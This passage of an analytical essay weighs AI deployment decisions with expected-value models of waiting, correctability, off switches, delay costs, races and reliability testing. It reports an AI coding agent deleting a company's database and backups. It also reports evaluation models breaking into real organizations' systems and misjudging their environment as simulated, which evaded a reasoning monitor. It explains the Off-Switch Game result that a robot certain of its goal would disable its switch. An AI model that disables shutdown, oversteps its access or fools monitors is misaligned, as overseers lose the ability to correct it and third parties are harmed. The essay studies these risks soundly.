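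The guarantee rests on a worst-case criterion. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by how well it would do under the least favourable way the firm might learn and, in one version, the least favourable preferences it might have, regardless of how likely those are. But they weigh the danger of the technology by its probability and set the height of the cap with an ordinary expected-value calculation, so a regulator who thought harm unlikely would set a high cap. The worst-case criterion supports using a cap instead of, for example, a tax, and a regulator with good evidence about a firm's incentives might do better on average with another policy.

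### Questions for a particular case

Anyone who argues for delay because "we will know more later" should be able to say what people will learn, because a general hope that science will advance gives no way to estimate how much the wait is worth. For the hospital system, people might learn whether it makes dangerous errors with unfamiliar patient records.

They should also say by when they expect an answer. In the hospital example, each year of delay costs $40 million and avoiding the irreversible loss is worth $50 million, so waiting one year for a certain answer is justified, but not two.

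What the company should do in the meantime depends on where the information would come from. If laboratory tests can provide it, the company can withhold the system while it runs them. If learning more requires some use of the system, a pilot may be best, provided the harm would show up at that scale. If only full deployment would reveal the danger, the company would learn nothing by waiting and has to decide on the evidence it has.

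Finally, information is useful here only if it could change the decision. In Epstein's example, a planner chooses how much farmland to pave for highways. Better information affects how much to pave now only if it helps the planner decide later whether to pave more. In the hospital example, the company should deploy next year if the chance of danger is below about 17%. A study that will move its estimate from 10% to either 5% or 15% is useless for this purpose, because the company would deploy either way. A study that will move it to either 0% or 20%, with equal probability, could change the decision. But waiting for that study would be worth only $50 million, and the company would still do better to deploy now.

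## What the ability to correct mistakes is worth

Full deployment was risky in the hospital example because nobody could remove the system afterwards. Suppose instead that the company learns after a year whether the system is dangerous and that, if it is, the hospitals can remove it before it does any damage with probability r. This probability is the system's correctability, the chance that people can stop or undo a failure in time, given that one has happened.

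If removal is impossible, deploying now is worth $80 million. With a 10% chance of danger and $500 million at stake, the ability to remove the system adds 0.1 × 500 × r. In millions of dollars, deploying now is then worth

80 + 50r

Waiting a year to learn is worth $90 million, so deploying now is better if the probability that removal works, r, exceeds 0.2. Removal that works 90% of the time adds $45 million to the value of deploying now, bringing it to $125 million.

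The rule for acting now becomes g > ap(1 − r)L. When r is 0.9, the company should deploy if the chance of danger is below 80%. That threshold would be 8% if nobody could remove the system. Near 80%, the company would be deploying a system it thought was probably dangerous, so it would need excellent evidence that r is 0.9.

The calculation also assumes that removal prevents the whole loss. Suppose the $500 million of damage builds up evenly over the second year and the hospitals need three months to remove the system. Even if removal is certain to work, it saves only $375 million, so it is worth $37.5 million instead of $50 million. If they need ten months, removal is worth about $8 million, and waiting is again the better plan.

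Some losses build up much faster. Faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital lost $440 million in 45 minutes, an average of almost $10 million a minute. Even a reliable off switch would have saved the firm nothing if it took an hour to use.

### The off-switch formula

Let U be the value to people of letting a system run, which may be negative, and let switching it off be worth 0. If people learn U and can then switch the system off, that power is worth

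E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where E stands for the expected value. In the first term, people let the system run only when running it does good. In the second, they have no switch and must choose between always running the system and never running it. In the second year of the hospital example, U is $100 million with probability 0.9 and −$500 million with probability 0.1. The first term is $90 million and the second is $40 million, so the switch is worth $50 million, the same as certain removal.

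The formula always gives the smaller of two amounts: the expected gain from the good cases and the expected loss from the bad ones. For the second year alone, in millions of dollars:

| Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected gain if people run it only when harmless | Expected loss if people run it only when dangerous | Value of a perfect off switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 5 | 5 |
| 10% | 90 | 50 | 50 |
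| 17% | 83 | 85 | 83 |
| 30% | 70 | 150 | 70 |
| 50% | 50 | 250 | 50 |

The switch is worth most when the decision whether to run the system is close. If the chance of danger is 10%, people would run the system even without the switch, so the switch protects them if the system turns out to be dangerous. At 50%, the switch lets them use a system they would otherwise have rejected, so pessimists have as much reason to want it as optimists do. Someone who sees a 1% chance of danger would pay $5 million for the switch, but would pay $59 million if the possible loss were $5.9 billion.

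The formula follows from a result in *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which examines when an AI would leave its off switch working. In the game, a robot can act at once and bypass the human, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. The robot wants whatever is good for the human but is unsure what that is. If the human never makes a mistake, the robot can't lose by letting them decide, because they will block the action only when it would do harm, which the robot also wants to avoid. As long as the robot thinks the action could be either good or harmful, it strictly prefers to leave the switch working, even if it is confident that the action is good.

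A robot that is certain of its goal has no such reason to leave its off switch working. If it thinks the human might wrongly switch it off, it does better by disabling the switch. Stuart Russell, one of the paper's authors, summed up this incentive elsewhere as "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead".

The proof does not cover a misaligned AI, because it assumes that the AI already wants what is good for people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If the robot had another source, it might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself. Making the robot less certain also has a drawback, because a robot that is more uncertain than its evidence justifies does less useful work. In their simulations, this loss was larger when the robot had more actions to choose from.

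### When people press the switch by mistake

People can fail to switch off a dangerous system, and they can also switch off a harmless one. If they stop a dangerous hospital system with probability r and a harmless one with probability f, the switch is worth, in millions of dollars,

50r − 90f

With r at 0.9 and f at 0.1, the ability to correct mistakes is worth $36 million. If people stopped half of all harmless systems, that value would fall to zero. A switch that stopped systems at random half the time would be worth minus $20 million.

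Hadfield-Menell and colleagues separate the same two effects. One part of their formula is the loss from shutdowns unrelated to the merits of the action. The other is the gain from people's tendency to stop bad actions more often than good ones. In their example, a self-driving car taking a lone toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch, because a toddler has little idea whether the car is driving badly.

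Their model of human error assumes that people make most of their mistakes when little is at stake. This may be too generous to people in an emergency, who have little time and may have poor information. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops both this assumption and the one that the robot's beliefs follow a bell curve, because neither is usually realistic. It allows any pattern of beliefs and errors, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. The practical lesson for anyone deciding whether to rely on an off switch is to measure wrong shutdowns as well as missed ones. Operators who have had many false alarms may also become slower to act on a real one.

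### Correctability and the permitted failure rate

Suppose a system fails with probability p, each failure is corrected with probability r, and an uncorrected failure causes a loss L. If a corrected failure causes no loss, the expected loss is p(1 − r)L. When r is 0.99, only one failure in 100 causes the loss, so the system can fail 100 times as often as one whose failures can't be corrected and still have the same expected loss.

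For the AI agent with $1 billion a year in benefits and a possible $1 trillion catastrophe, the yearly limits on serious failures become:

| Correctability | Break-even failure rate | Best failure rate | Safety spending at the best rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $69 million |
| 0.5 | 1 in 500 | 1 in 50,000 | $62 million |
| 0.9 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 | $46 million |
| 0.99 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 1,000 | $23 million |

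Before any safety work, the agent had a 1-in-100 chance of failing each year and was expected to do $9 billion more harm than good a year. If people could correct 99% of its failures, the same agent would be worth $900 million a year.

That comparison overstates the value of correction because the developer could have prevented most failures instead. If the developer chooses the best failure rate in each case, the agent is worth $921 million a year without correction and $967 million with it, so the developer should pay up to $46 million a year for the ability to correct 99% of failures. Correction is worth far more when prevention is expensive. If dividing the failure rate by e cost $1 billion each time instead of $10 million, no amount of safety spending would make the agent worth deploying without correction. With 99% of failures corrected, the agent would be worth $900 million a year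 with no further spending on prevention.

Corrected failures usually cost something too. If stopping the agent and cleaning up after it cost $10 billion each time, the break-even rate at a correctability of 0.99 would be about 1 in 20 a year instead of 1 in 10. Even if correction always worked, the break-even rate could not exceed 1 in 10. The cost of correction matters more as the permitted failure rate rises, because a system allowed to fail 100 times as often will need correcting far more often.

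### Correction during a real failure

Suppose operators have used an agent's stop command 1,000 times. It worked in all 980 drills but in only 10 of 20 real failures. The command has worked 99% of the time overall, but the agent's correctability, which counts only real failures, is 50%. The permitted failure rate therefore doubles instead of rising a hundredfold.

A regulator who used the overall figure would accept a 1 in 10 chance of the agent failing each year. Half of those failures would become catastrophes. The expected loss would be $50 billion a year, for a benefit of $1 billion.

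The two figures differ when whatever causes the failure also disables the correction. Oil wells have blowout preventers, devices on the wellhead that can cut the pipe and seal the well. POGO, an American watchdog group, points out that people generally discovered malfunctions in these devices in calm conditions, such as tests and inspections, but the devices may be hardest to operate when a well is erupting. The preventer on the Deepwater Horizon's well had six redundant ways of activating a key component, yet it did not seal the well in the 2010 disaster.

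In 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a start-up that makes software for car rental businesses. According to Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds*, the same command also deleted the backups stored with the data, and the outage lasted 30 hours. Those backups could normally have restored a lost or damaged file, but they were useless in a failure that deleted them too.

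Railway, the cloud company that hosted the database, already gave customers 48 hours to undo deletions made through its website. But as Railway's Mahmoud Abdelwahab explains, the agent sent its command through an older API, which deleted data immediately. An audit of deletions made on the website would have found that customers could undo them, but not that the API deleted data immediately.

To estimate correctability, testers therefore have to create the failure, or something close to it, and then try to correct it. Srivastava's method does this by forcing the customer-service agent to attempt forbidden refunds. A misaligned AI that resists being stopped is the hardest case to reproduce. Switching off a cooperative model gives little evidence about whether an uncooperative one could be stopped.

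### Tests that were not sealed

AI developers often run their riskiest experiments in isolated environments, where a failure should do no harm. A developer who trusts the isolation can reasonably accept a high failure rate inside it. In a September 2026 assessment, Anthropic described four incidents in which that trust was misplaced. Its Claude models were taking cybersecurity tests built by an outside partner and were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected, and they broke into the systems of real organizations.

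The models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, because the purpose was to measure what they could do. Isolation was therefore the main protection, and one mistake removed it in repeated runs. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), Anthropic's first report on the matter, covers three of the incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs the company had reviewed, or about 1 in 23,500. That is a poor rate for break-ins at companies unconnected to the test, though it would be excellent for errors that people can easily correct.

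Nobody could correct these failures until someone noticed them. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and Anthropic found them in July, after a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to look. The two affected organizations it had reached by the time of the report had not detected anything. The first search missed a fourth incident, from January, which Anthropic found in August. Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

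Anthropic also checked whether its newer monitors would have caught the behaviour. Its live monitors, which can block a model's actions, caught it reliably. Another type, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the most serious case. The model had concluded, against considerable evidence, that its surroundings were simulated, and the monitor accepted its reasoning. The same biased reasoning therefore contributed to the failure and prevented the monitor from detecting it. The monitor caught the other incidents, so its average performance would not have revealed this weakness.

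The incidents are evidence about a particular set of tests, in which people had told the models to attack something. Anthropic thinks the behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. But the incidents show that there is some chance that a system believed to be contained is not. If a developer believes that a failure inside a test would cost nothing, but there is a 1-in-1,000 chance that the test is open to the world and a failure would then cost $100 million, each failure has an expected cost of $100,000.

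### What people can and cannot take back

Most failures are partly reversible. In the most serious of Anthropic's incidents, a model uploaded a malicious software package to a public repository. The repository's security systems removed it after about an hour, but by then 15 real systems had downloaded and run it. The model used login details from one of them to enter a security company's systems. Removing the package stopped further downloads but did not undo any of this.

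The PocketOS deletion was less damaging than it first appeared because Railway recovered the data, according to Tom's Hardware. PocketOS still lost 30 hours of service, and counting on a recovery would have been unwise because the deletion had no built-in undo.

Publishing a model's weights is the clearest example of an irreversible event. In early 2023 Meta shared the weights of its LLaMA model with approved researchers only, and about a week later someone posted them online for anyone to download. A developer in that position can neither recover the copies nor add safeguards to them.

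| Failure | What people can undo | What they cannot undo |
|---|---|---|
| A model on the developer's own computers gives harmful answers | The developer can change the model or cut off access | Harm to people who have already acted on the answers |
| An agent deletes a company's data | The company can restore it if a separate copy survives | The outage, and any data with no surviving copy |
| A model uploads malicious software to a public site | The site can remove it | Its effects on systems that have already run it |
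| Someone publishes a dangerous model's weights | The developer can stop sharing them | Copies that other people keep, change or pass on |

The order is only a rough guide, because a failure's place in the table depends on timing and preparation as much as on its type. The harm from a bad answer is irreversible if someone follows it and dies. A deletion is only a nuisance if the company notices quickly and has a separate copy.

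People can also change how reversible a step is. After the PocketOS incident, Railway (2026) extended its 48-hour undo period to deletions made by programs. That probably costs little more than two days of storage, and it works whether a person, a script or an AI agent made the mistake. But the period has to be longer than people take to notice a problem. Two days is ample when a company's whole database vanishes, but it would have been far too short for errors like the January break-in, which went unnoticed for about seven months.

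### Where to be strict

These differences affect where a developer should spend effort on reliability. The agent's best rate of catastrophe, 1 in 100,000 a year, allows each of its 10 million yearly actions a 1-in-a-trillion chance of causing one. Suppose people can reliably undo 99% of those actions, such as editing a draft or moving a file, before they do serious harm. The whole allowance can then be divided among the remaining 100,000, such as sending large payments or deleting backups, which gives each a limit of 1 in 10 billion. That is still very strict, but 100 times looser. About 400 of these actions would occur per working day, few enough for a team of people to approve each one.

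The same reasoning supports strict requirements on the means of correction, namely the off switch, separate backups, access limits, and the monitoring that shows people when to use them. Raising correctability from 0.99 to 0.999 cuts the expected loss as much as making every kind of failure ten times rarer. A good off switch also covers failures nobody predicted, whereas developers can usually fix only faults they know about. But many parts of the system then depend on the same few protections, so an error in one of these protections does more damage than an error almost anywhere else.

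When mistakes can be corrected, ordinary reliability may be enough. If an agent formats a report badly and someone notices and corrects it, meeting a requirement of one error in a billion would take far more effort than it saved. Even small errors can add up, though, so the developer still has to compare the effort of correcting them with the effort of preventing them.

Microsoft has drafted rules along these lines for its own AI models. Help Net Security's *Microsoft sets security and safety rules for its AI models* (2026) reports that the draft requires models to respect any attempt to interrupt, correct or shut them down. Models must not bypass restrictions, hide traces of their actions from human auditors, or keep working after their authorization has expired. Companies and users who customize a model cannot override these requirements. According to Digital Trends' *Microsoft’s new AI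 rulebook puts human control above everything else*, a model should fail a task if it can finish it only by breaking a rule.

The code has fixed rules on human control and on certain severe harms. Outside those rules, models should weigh the likelihood, severity and reversibility of harm against what is lost by refusing legitimate requests. The expected-loss argument supports a similar division, in which fixed rules protect the means of correction and models handle most other requests by weighing harms and benefits.

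The draft is a statement of intent. When Microsoft published it in September 2026, the company had not yet trained any model on it, and a revised version is supposed to guide development from 2027. Even a model trained on the final code might accept shutdown in routine tests and resist it in the rare situation where its training had failed. A regulator should therefore not raise the permitted failure rate without evidence that people can still stop the models when something has already gone wrong.

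## Counting the benefits lost to caution

In the hospital example, waiting a year cost $40 million in lost benefits, and some of those benefits could be lives saved. US agencies value a life at about $10 million when they set safety rules, as the economist Charles Jones notes in *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?* (2025). At that value, a system that saved four patients a year would bring $40 million in benefits. If the company waited a year and then learned that the system was harmless, it could still deploy the system, but the four deaths during that year would be irreversible.

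### Irreversible losses on both sides

Sunstein has argued that irreversible losses can lie on both sides of a regulatory decision. A government may prevent deaths by blocking a dangerous product but cause them by blocking a useful medicine. Rules can also be hard to reverse. Companies spend money to comply and may then lobby to keep the rules because the rules shut out competitors.

This gives regulators an option value of their own. A government that holds off can still regulate next year, when it knows more, but it may be unable to repeal a rule it has already passed. Suppose the government bans the hospital system for a year while researchers find out whether it is dangerous. If the government is certain to lift the ban on a harmless system, the ban is worth $90 million, compared with $80 million for immediate deployment. If there is a chance e that the ban stays in place anyway, its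 value in millions of dollars is

90(1 − e)

The ban is then better than deployment only if e is below about 11%.

An expiry date lowers e, but someone can always extend it. Nick Bostrom suggests in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that a pause could continue indefinitely if the people in charge are never very old or very sick. Each new group in charge would have its own reasons to wait a little longer.

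The case for regulating late holds only if late regulation will still work. It is reasonable to expect this for a system the developer can withdraw, but not for a model whose weights are about to become public.

### How much risk faster growth could justify

For the most powerful AI systems, the lost benefits could be enormous. In *The AI Dilemma* (2024), Jones asked what one-time risk of human extinction would be worth taking if AI raised economic growth to 10% a year. The answer was about 33% with logarithmic utility, but 2% or less with more sharply curved utility.

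If relative risk aversion is 1, utility is logarithmic and every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to welfare, so growth never stops being valuable. If it is above 1, welfare has a ceiling, and people already near it have little to gain from a gamble.

The acceptable risk was far higher if AI also halved mortality, because extra years of life are worth having even to someone who has no use for more money. A person with a 2.5% chance of dying each year who discounts the future at 3% has a discounted life expectancy of 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 years. Halving their mortality raises it to about 23.5 years, so they could accept a 23% risk of immediate death in exchange, even if AI brought them nothing else.

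Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask a similar question about transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people. They compare total welfare without it (W₀) with total welfare if it arrives and goes well (W₁). If extinction counts as zero, developing it is worthwhile when the probability of extinction is below

1 − W₀/W₁

This is the earlier break-even formula with welfare in place of dollars. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year without transformative AI. If transformative AI would raise growth to 30% and the discount rate is 3%, the highest acceptable risk is about 45% at a risk aversion of 1 and 0.28% at 1.5. (One passage in the paper gives the second figure as 0.0028%, but the results table and later discussion support 0.28%.) Most estimates of individual risk aversion are above 1, so they conclude that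 a benevolent planner would avoid transformative AI unless it was almost completely safe.

That conclusion depends as much on how good life already is as on risk aversion. In their utility function, life is no better than death when consumption equals 1, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. At a risk aversion of 1.5, people today would have 99.5% of the maximum welfare that consumption could give them, and a year of life would be worth about 430 times a year's consumption.

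Jones's figures are far lower. He values the whole remaining life of an average American at about 180 times annual consumption. Over 40 years, that makes each year of life worth about 4.5 years of consumption. Putting this value into Growiec and Prettner's formula, and changing nothing else, gives very different limits:

| Relative risk aversion | Highest acceptable risk, as published | With a year of life worth 4.5 years' consumption |
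|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | 65% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% | 20% |
| 2 | 0.001% | 10% |

The right-hand column is probably too permissive. The $10 million figure comes from decisions about small risks to individuals, and people may want far more compensation for a large risk to everyone. Slower growth would also lower the published limit at a risk aversion of 1, from 45% to about 9% if AI raised growth only to 5%. Even so, a regulator should not treat 0.28% as the result of ordinary risk aversion alone.

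A planner may also accept a risk and still be willing to give up a lot to reduce it. At a risk aversion of 1, the planner would take a 45% chance of extinction if the only alternative were to do without transformative AI, but would also give up 87.5% of consumption every year to remove a 10% chance of extinction. The AI agent's break-even failure rate was likewise much higher than the rate at which more safety stopped being worthwhile.

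Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that starts with good goals but nobody can correct later. In their example, this AI causes extinction after 50 years, and there is a further 0.003% chance of extinction at the start. At a risk aversion of 1.5, the planner would accept up to a 1.2% chance of getting this kind of AI. That is about four times the limit for immediate extinction, because people would first enjoy 50 years of rapid growth.

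Discounting at 3% a year also cuts the weight of anything more than 50 years away to less than a quarter. With the lower value of life, the limit for an AI that nobody can correct would rise from 1.2% to about 84%. Few people would accept such odds for their grandchildren, which is a good reason to doubt that 3% is the right discount rate for extinction.

### Paying for safety without waiting

A society can also be cautious by spending money on safety. In the 2025 paper, Jones assumes people will develop advanced AI and asks how much they should spend to make it safer. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each American, more than the country's yearly output of about $85,000 per person. If the danger will come in the next 10 to 20 years, spending 5–10% of income a year could be justified, provided that the spending reduces the risk.

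To allow for how well it works, Jones derives a formula for s, the share of output to spend on safety:

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%, and the value of life is measured in years of consumption. With cautious guesses of 0.01 for effectiveness, 1% for the risk and 180 for the value of life, the right-hand side is 0.018, so s is about 1.8%.

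The best level of spending is higher in the full model. In the main case, the risk is 1%, spending can remove at most half of it, and spending a whole year's output would achieve half of that maximum reduction. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for a decade. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with the risk anywhere between 0% and 2% and wide ranges for the other inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of output and was at least 1% in 65% of the simulations. Spending nothing was best in 33%, generally because the risk was very small or money did little to reduce it.

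None of this counts future generations, and a person who is 99% sure that AI will go well can accept all of it. Effectiveness is the weakest input, because nobody knows what spending a year's output would achieve. One percent of American output is almost $300 billion, and the field might not be able to spend that much well. But Growiec and Prettner cite an estimate that people spent only about $50 million on reducing catastrophic risks from AI in 2020, so spending could grow a lot from that level and still be below the amounts in Jones's model.

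### People who die while others wait

Bostrom compares developing superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a fatal disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and if development went well, a superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. Bostrom deliberately counts only people alive now.

He assumes that the average person has 40 years left. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching it at once, with a probability x of killing everyone, would lengthen the average life if

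(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any x below about 97%.

The limit depends heavily on how much the added years are worth. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the limit would be 33%. With the full 1,400 years and a 3% discount rate, it would be 44%, because distant centuries would count for almost nothing. Bostrom also notes that few people would take a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. His main adjustment for this is mild. It values a life of n years at n^0.74, which makes a 1,400-year life worth about 14 times as much as a 40-year one and lowers the limit only to 93%.

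The 97% is a break-even figure for a choice between now and never. In Bostrom's next model, people can wait while safety research reduces the danger. Before the launch they die at a rate m₀ of 2.5% a year, and after a successful launch at a rate m₁ of about 0.07%. If research reduces the risk at a continuous rate r, the average life is longest if the launch happens when the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

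At that point, the years of life gained by making the launch slightly safer equal the years lost by people who die before it. The formula gives these waiting times:

| Fall in risk per year | Starting risk 5% | Starting risk 20% | Starting risk 50% | Starting risk 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None | 14 years |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9 years | 14 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
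| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The longest waits are justified when research reduces the risk at a moderate rate. If research hardly reduces the risk, waiting is usually pointless, and if it reduces the risk very quickly, a short wait is enough. Even for existing people who stand to gain 1,400 years of life, launching at a 50% risk would be a mistake if a year of research could halve that risk.

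Older people have reason to accept a higher risk than younger people. If the risk falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left to live should want to launch at a risk of about 48%, and someone with 60 years left at about 13%. Bostrom argues that giving extra weight to people who are badly off would usually favour an earlier launch, since many of them are old, ill or poor.

Bostrom says that these results do not support any particular policy by themselves, so they are not a case for racing ahead. He expects safety research to be most productive just after the first capable system exists, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. He therefore suggests moving quickly to that point and then pausing for months or a few years before full deployment.

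If tests can show how dangerous the system is, Bostrom prefers to let the results determine the launch date rather than fix it in advance. Developers would launch soon if the system kept passing and wait longer if it kept failing. He also lists ways a pause could do harm. Work could move to the military or to less careful countries, or computing power could build up and make progress more abrupt afterwards. He finds a pause relatively attractive when a leading developer uses its lead for safety work, because the pause ends when a competitor catches up, but the leaders are only a few months ahead.

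Bostrom counts only existing people, which is open to two objections. One is that extinction is worse than the same number of separate deaths. Growiec and Prettner point out that when individuals die, others survive and have children, so a species has reason to be more averse to a risk that everyone shares than to equal but independent risks. The other is that future generations matter too. Bostrom leaves them for later work, and notes his earlier finding that very long delays could be best for humanity as a whole if they made extinction less likely.

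### A limit on risk and a limit on delay

Several proposals for pacing AI development are meant to limit the danger without an indefinite delay. The AI Futures Project has proposed a cap on each company's monthly risk. Gan describes its three other options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety research, and a rule that labs do their research with older models. Amodei has argued that slower progress could give safety work an extra year or two.

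A regulator who caps the monthly risk does not know how much delay the cap will cause. In Gan's simulation, the cap delays development by 12 months under his main estimate of how productive safety research is, 25 months if it is half as productive, and 52 months if it is a quarter as productive. A rule that fixes how labs use their computing power makes the delay predictable but leaves the remaining risk uncertain.

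Gan's combination of a risk ceiling and a 12-month deadline is meant to limit both risk and delay, but it works only if safety research is productive enough. No rule can guarantee both limits if research might be less than 57% as productive as the main estimate. If research is at least 69% as productive, a year of safety research followed by development at the original pace meets both limits. Customers then receive no AI services for 30 months and lose 13% of the value they would have had over five years. If the regulator could rule out productivity below the main estimate, 7.5 months of initial research would be enough and the loss would be 4.1%. Evidence about how well safety research works is therefore valuable to customers as well.

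If safety research achieved nothing, slowing down could increase the risk of catastrophe, because each month with a dangerous model in the world adds risk and a slower lab spends more months with each model. In Gan's scenario, minimum shares for customers and safety research would then raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points. Making labs do their research with models 21 months old would raise it by about 17 points.

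A monthly ceiling is also less strict than it sounds. Gan's ceiling allows a combined risk of just under 5% a month from three companies. If the risk stayed at the ceiling for all 30 months, the chance of catastrophe would be 77%, so a regulator who wants to limit the total risk should cap it directly. The total risk under Gan's plan is much lower because the monthly risk is far below the ceiling for most of the period.

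The scenario's 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed is pessimistic compared with other estimates Gan cites, including 25% from one forecasting group and medians of 5–10% from surveys of AI researchers. When he reruns the scenario with lower risks, he lowers the ceiling in proportion, so the required productivity stays the same. If a regulator instead kept the ceiling fixed, and the full-speed risk were 10% with everything else the same, the minimum time for safety research would fall from about 17 months to about 6. An optimist can therefore support the same ceiling as a pessimist and expect a much shorter delay.

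Gan's results also qualify Bostrom's advice to pause late. If research is equally productive throughout, a 12-month pause works best at the start of the period Gan models, when AI has just learned to automate software engineering. It cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If research instead triples in productivity as AI improves, and half of what researchers learn early on loses its value, the best pause starts after about nine months. Even then, it leaves a 27% risk, compared with 30% for an immediate pause. These results conflict only partly with Bostrom's advice, since Gan's starting point is already an advanced stage of development. But a developer who plans to pause late should have evidence that late research will be much more useful, because pausing cannot undo the risks already taken.

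### When a rival will not wait

The argument for waiting to learn relied on a harmless system being worth just as much a year later. But in a race, a rival may take the market first. If the chance of that is above 11%, the hospital company does better to deploy at once. The arithmetic is the same as for a ban that might never end. Society may lose much less than the company does, because patients can benefit from the rival's system instead.

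Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a harsher race between two developers. The first to deploy wins almost everything, and a catastrophe hurts both equally. Suppose the prize is $100 billion, deployment costs $10 billion, there is a 90% chance that the system is safe, and a catastrophe would cost each developer $2 trillion. In billions of dollars, the expected results are:

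deploy first: 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 2,000 − 10 = −120

let the rival deploy: −0.1 × 2,000 = −200

Both results are terrible, but deploying first is better by $80 billion. If a catastrophe cost $4 trillion instead, both results would be $200 billion worse and the difference would still be $80 billion. Because the size of the catastrophe doesn't change the difference, it cannot deter either developer from deploying first. Each prefers to deploy first whenever the prize is above about $11 billion, but deployment has a positive expected value for the winner only if the prize is above $233 billion, and for the two developers together only if it is above $456 billion.

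A developer that is pessimistic about its rival's system has more reason to race. If it thinks its own system is 90% likely to be safe and the rival's only 80%, the advantage of going first grows from $80 billion to $280 billion. A developer that is very worried about catastrophe and trusts only itself may therefore rush the most.

The cancellation depends on the rival deploying if the developer does not. If the rival might hold back too, waiting could avoid the catastrophe. With these figures, and with mutual restraint given a value of zero, waiting is better if there is more than a 40% chance that the rival will also wait. Tan cites earlier work in which restraint is stable if the expected damage is larger than the advantage of going first, but that work describes developers before a race has begun. Whether waiting still has value under competition therefore depends on what each side believes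 about the other.

Tan's remedies change the payoffs. If the loser received about 49% of the prize in this example, the incentive to deploy too early would disappear. A penalty that fell only on a developer of an unsafe system would also work, but it would have to be $4 trillion, which Tan accepts nobody could post. Smaller penalties would still help. Inspections can reassure a developer that its rival is far behind, but they can also prompt it to rush by revealing that the rival is close.

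A company in such a race may lose if it adopts a strict requirement alone. The same requirement can be worthwhile if it binds every serious competitor, because then no company loses the race by meeting it.

### Which assumptions matter most

The curvature of utility and the value placed on a year of life matter most when the main benefit of AI is money. When the main benefit is longer lives, the answer depends more on whose welfare counts, how much weight the future gets, and how fast the risk falls.

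We can compare these by extending Bostrom's formula for the best risk at launch. Discounting adds the discount rate to the denominator. Someone who cares only about humanity's survival can replace the individual death rate with the yearly chance of extinction from other causes. In the last two rows, that chance is 0.1%, and a successful launch would eliminate it.

| Who or what counts | Discount rate | Fall in AI risk per year | Highest risk at which to launch |
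|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | 0% | 1% | 69% |
| People alive today | 0% | 10% | 19% |
| People alive today | 3% | 10% | 15% |
| People alive today | 0% | 50% | 3.4% |
| Humanity's survival | 0% | 10% | 0.9% |
| Humanity's survival | 0% | 50% | 0.1% |

Discounting makes little difference here, although it mattered a great deal when the choice was between now and never. Basing the limit on humanity's survival instead of on existing people makes it at least 20 times stricter. Which basis to use is mainly a moral choice, and people who agree about every fact may still disagree about it.

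The limit for people alive today ranges from 69% to 3.4% depending on how fast the risk falls, which is a question of fact. A regulator may be surprised that the permitted risk should be lower when safety research is going well, because each month of waiting then improves safety more. When research has stalled, waiting helps little, and a regulator who weighs lives lost to waiting as well as lives lost to AI should accept a higher risk.

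## Showing that a system meets the requirement

A permitted failure rate has little use unless someone can tell whether a system meets it. For the AI agent with $1 billion a year in benefits and a possible $1 trillion catastrophe, the break-even rate was 1 failure in 10 billion actions. Testing that rate directly would take 3,000 years at the agent's normal pace.

### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each trial and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. If testers see no failures, they can rule out any p that would have made such a clean run less than 5% likely. The largest p they cannot rule out satisfies

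(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 clean trials, testers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000.

A rate of 1 in 10 billion therefore requires 30 billion trials without a failure, and the agent takes only 10 million actions a year. One failure would raise the total to about 47 billion. An agent that only just met the limit would fail the 30-billion-trial test 95% of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, its true failure rate would have to be almost 60 times lower than the limit.

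Makers of self-driving cars have the same problem. According to *CUBICS* (2026), mileage alone is an impractical way to show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. But software testers can run simulated trials in parallel. At one cent each, 30 billion trials would cost $300 million, which might be worth paying for an agent that brings in $1 billion a year. Simulated trials are useful, however, only if they are independent and resemble real use.

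It is doubtful that an agent's actions are independent trials. *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) excludes agents with memory or tools from its method because one task can affect the next. If an agent's actions came in sessions of 1,000 that all succeeded or failed together, 30 billion actions would count as only 30 million independent trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 in 10 million.

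### Tests that resemble real use

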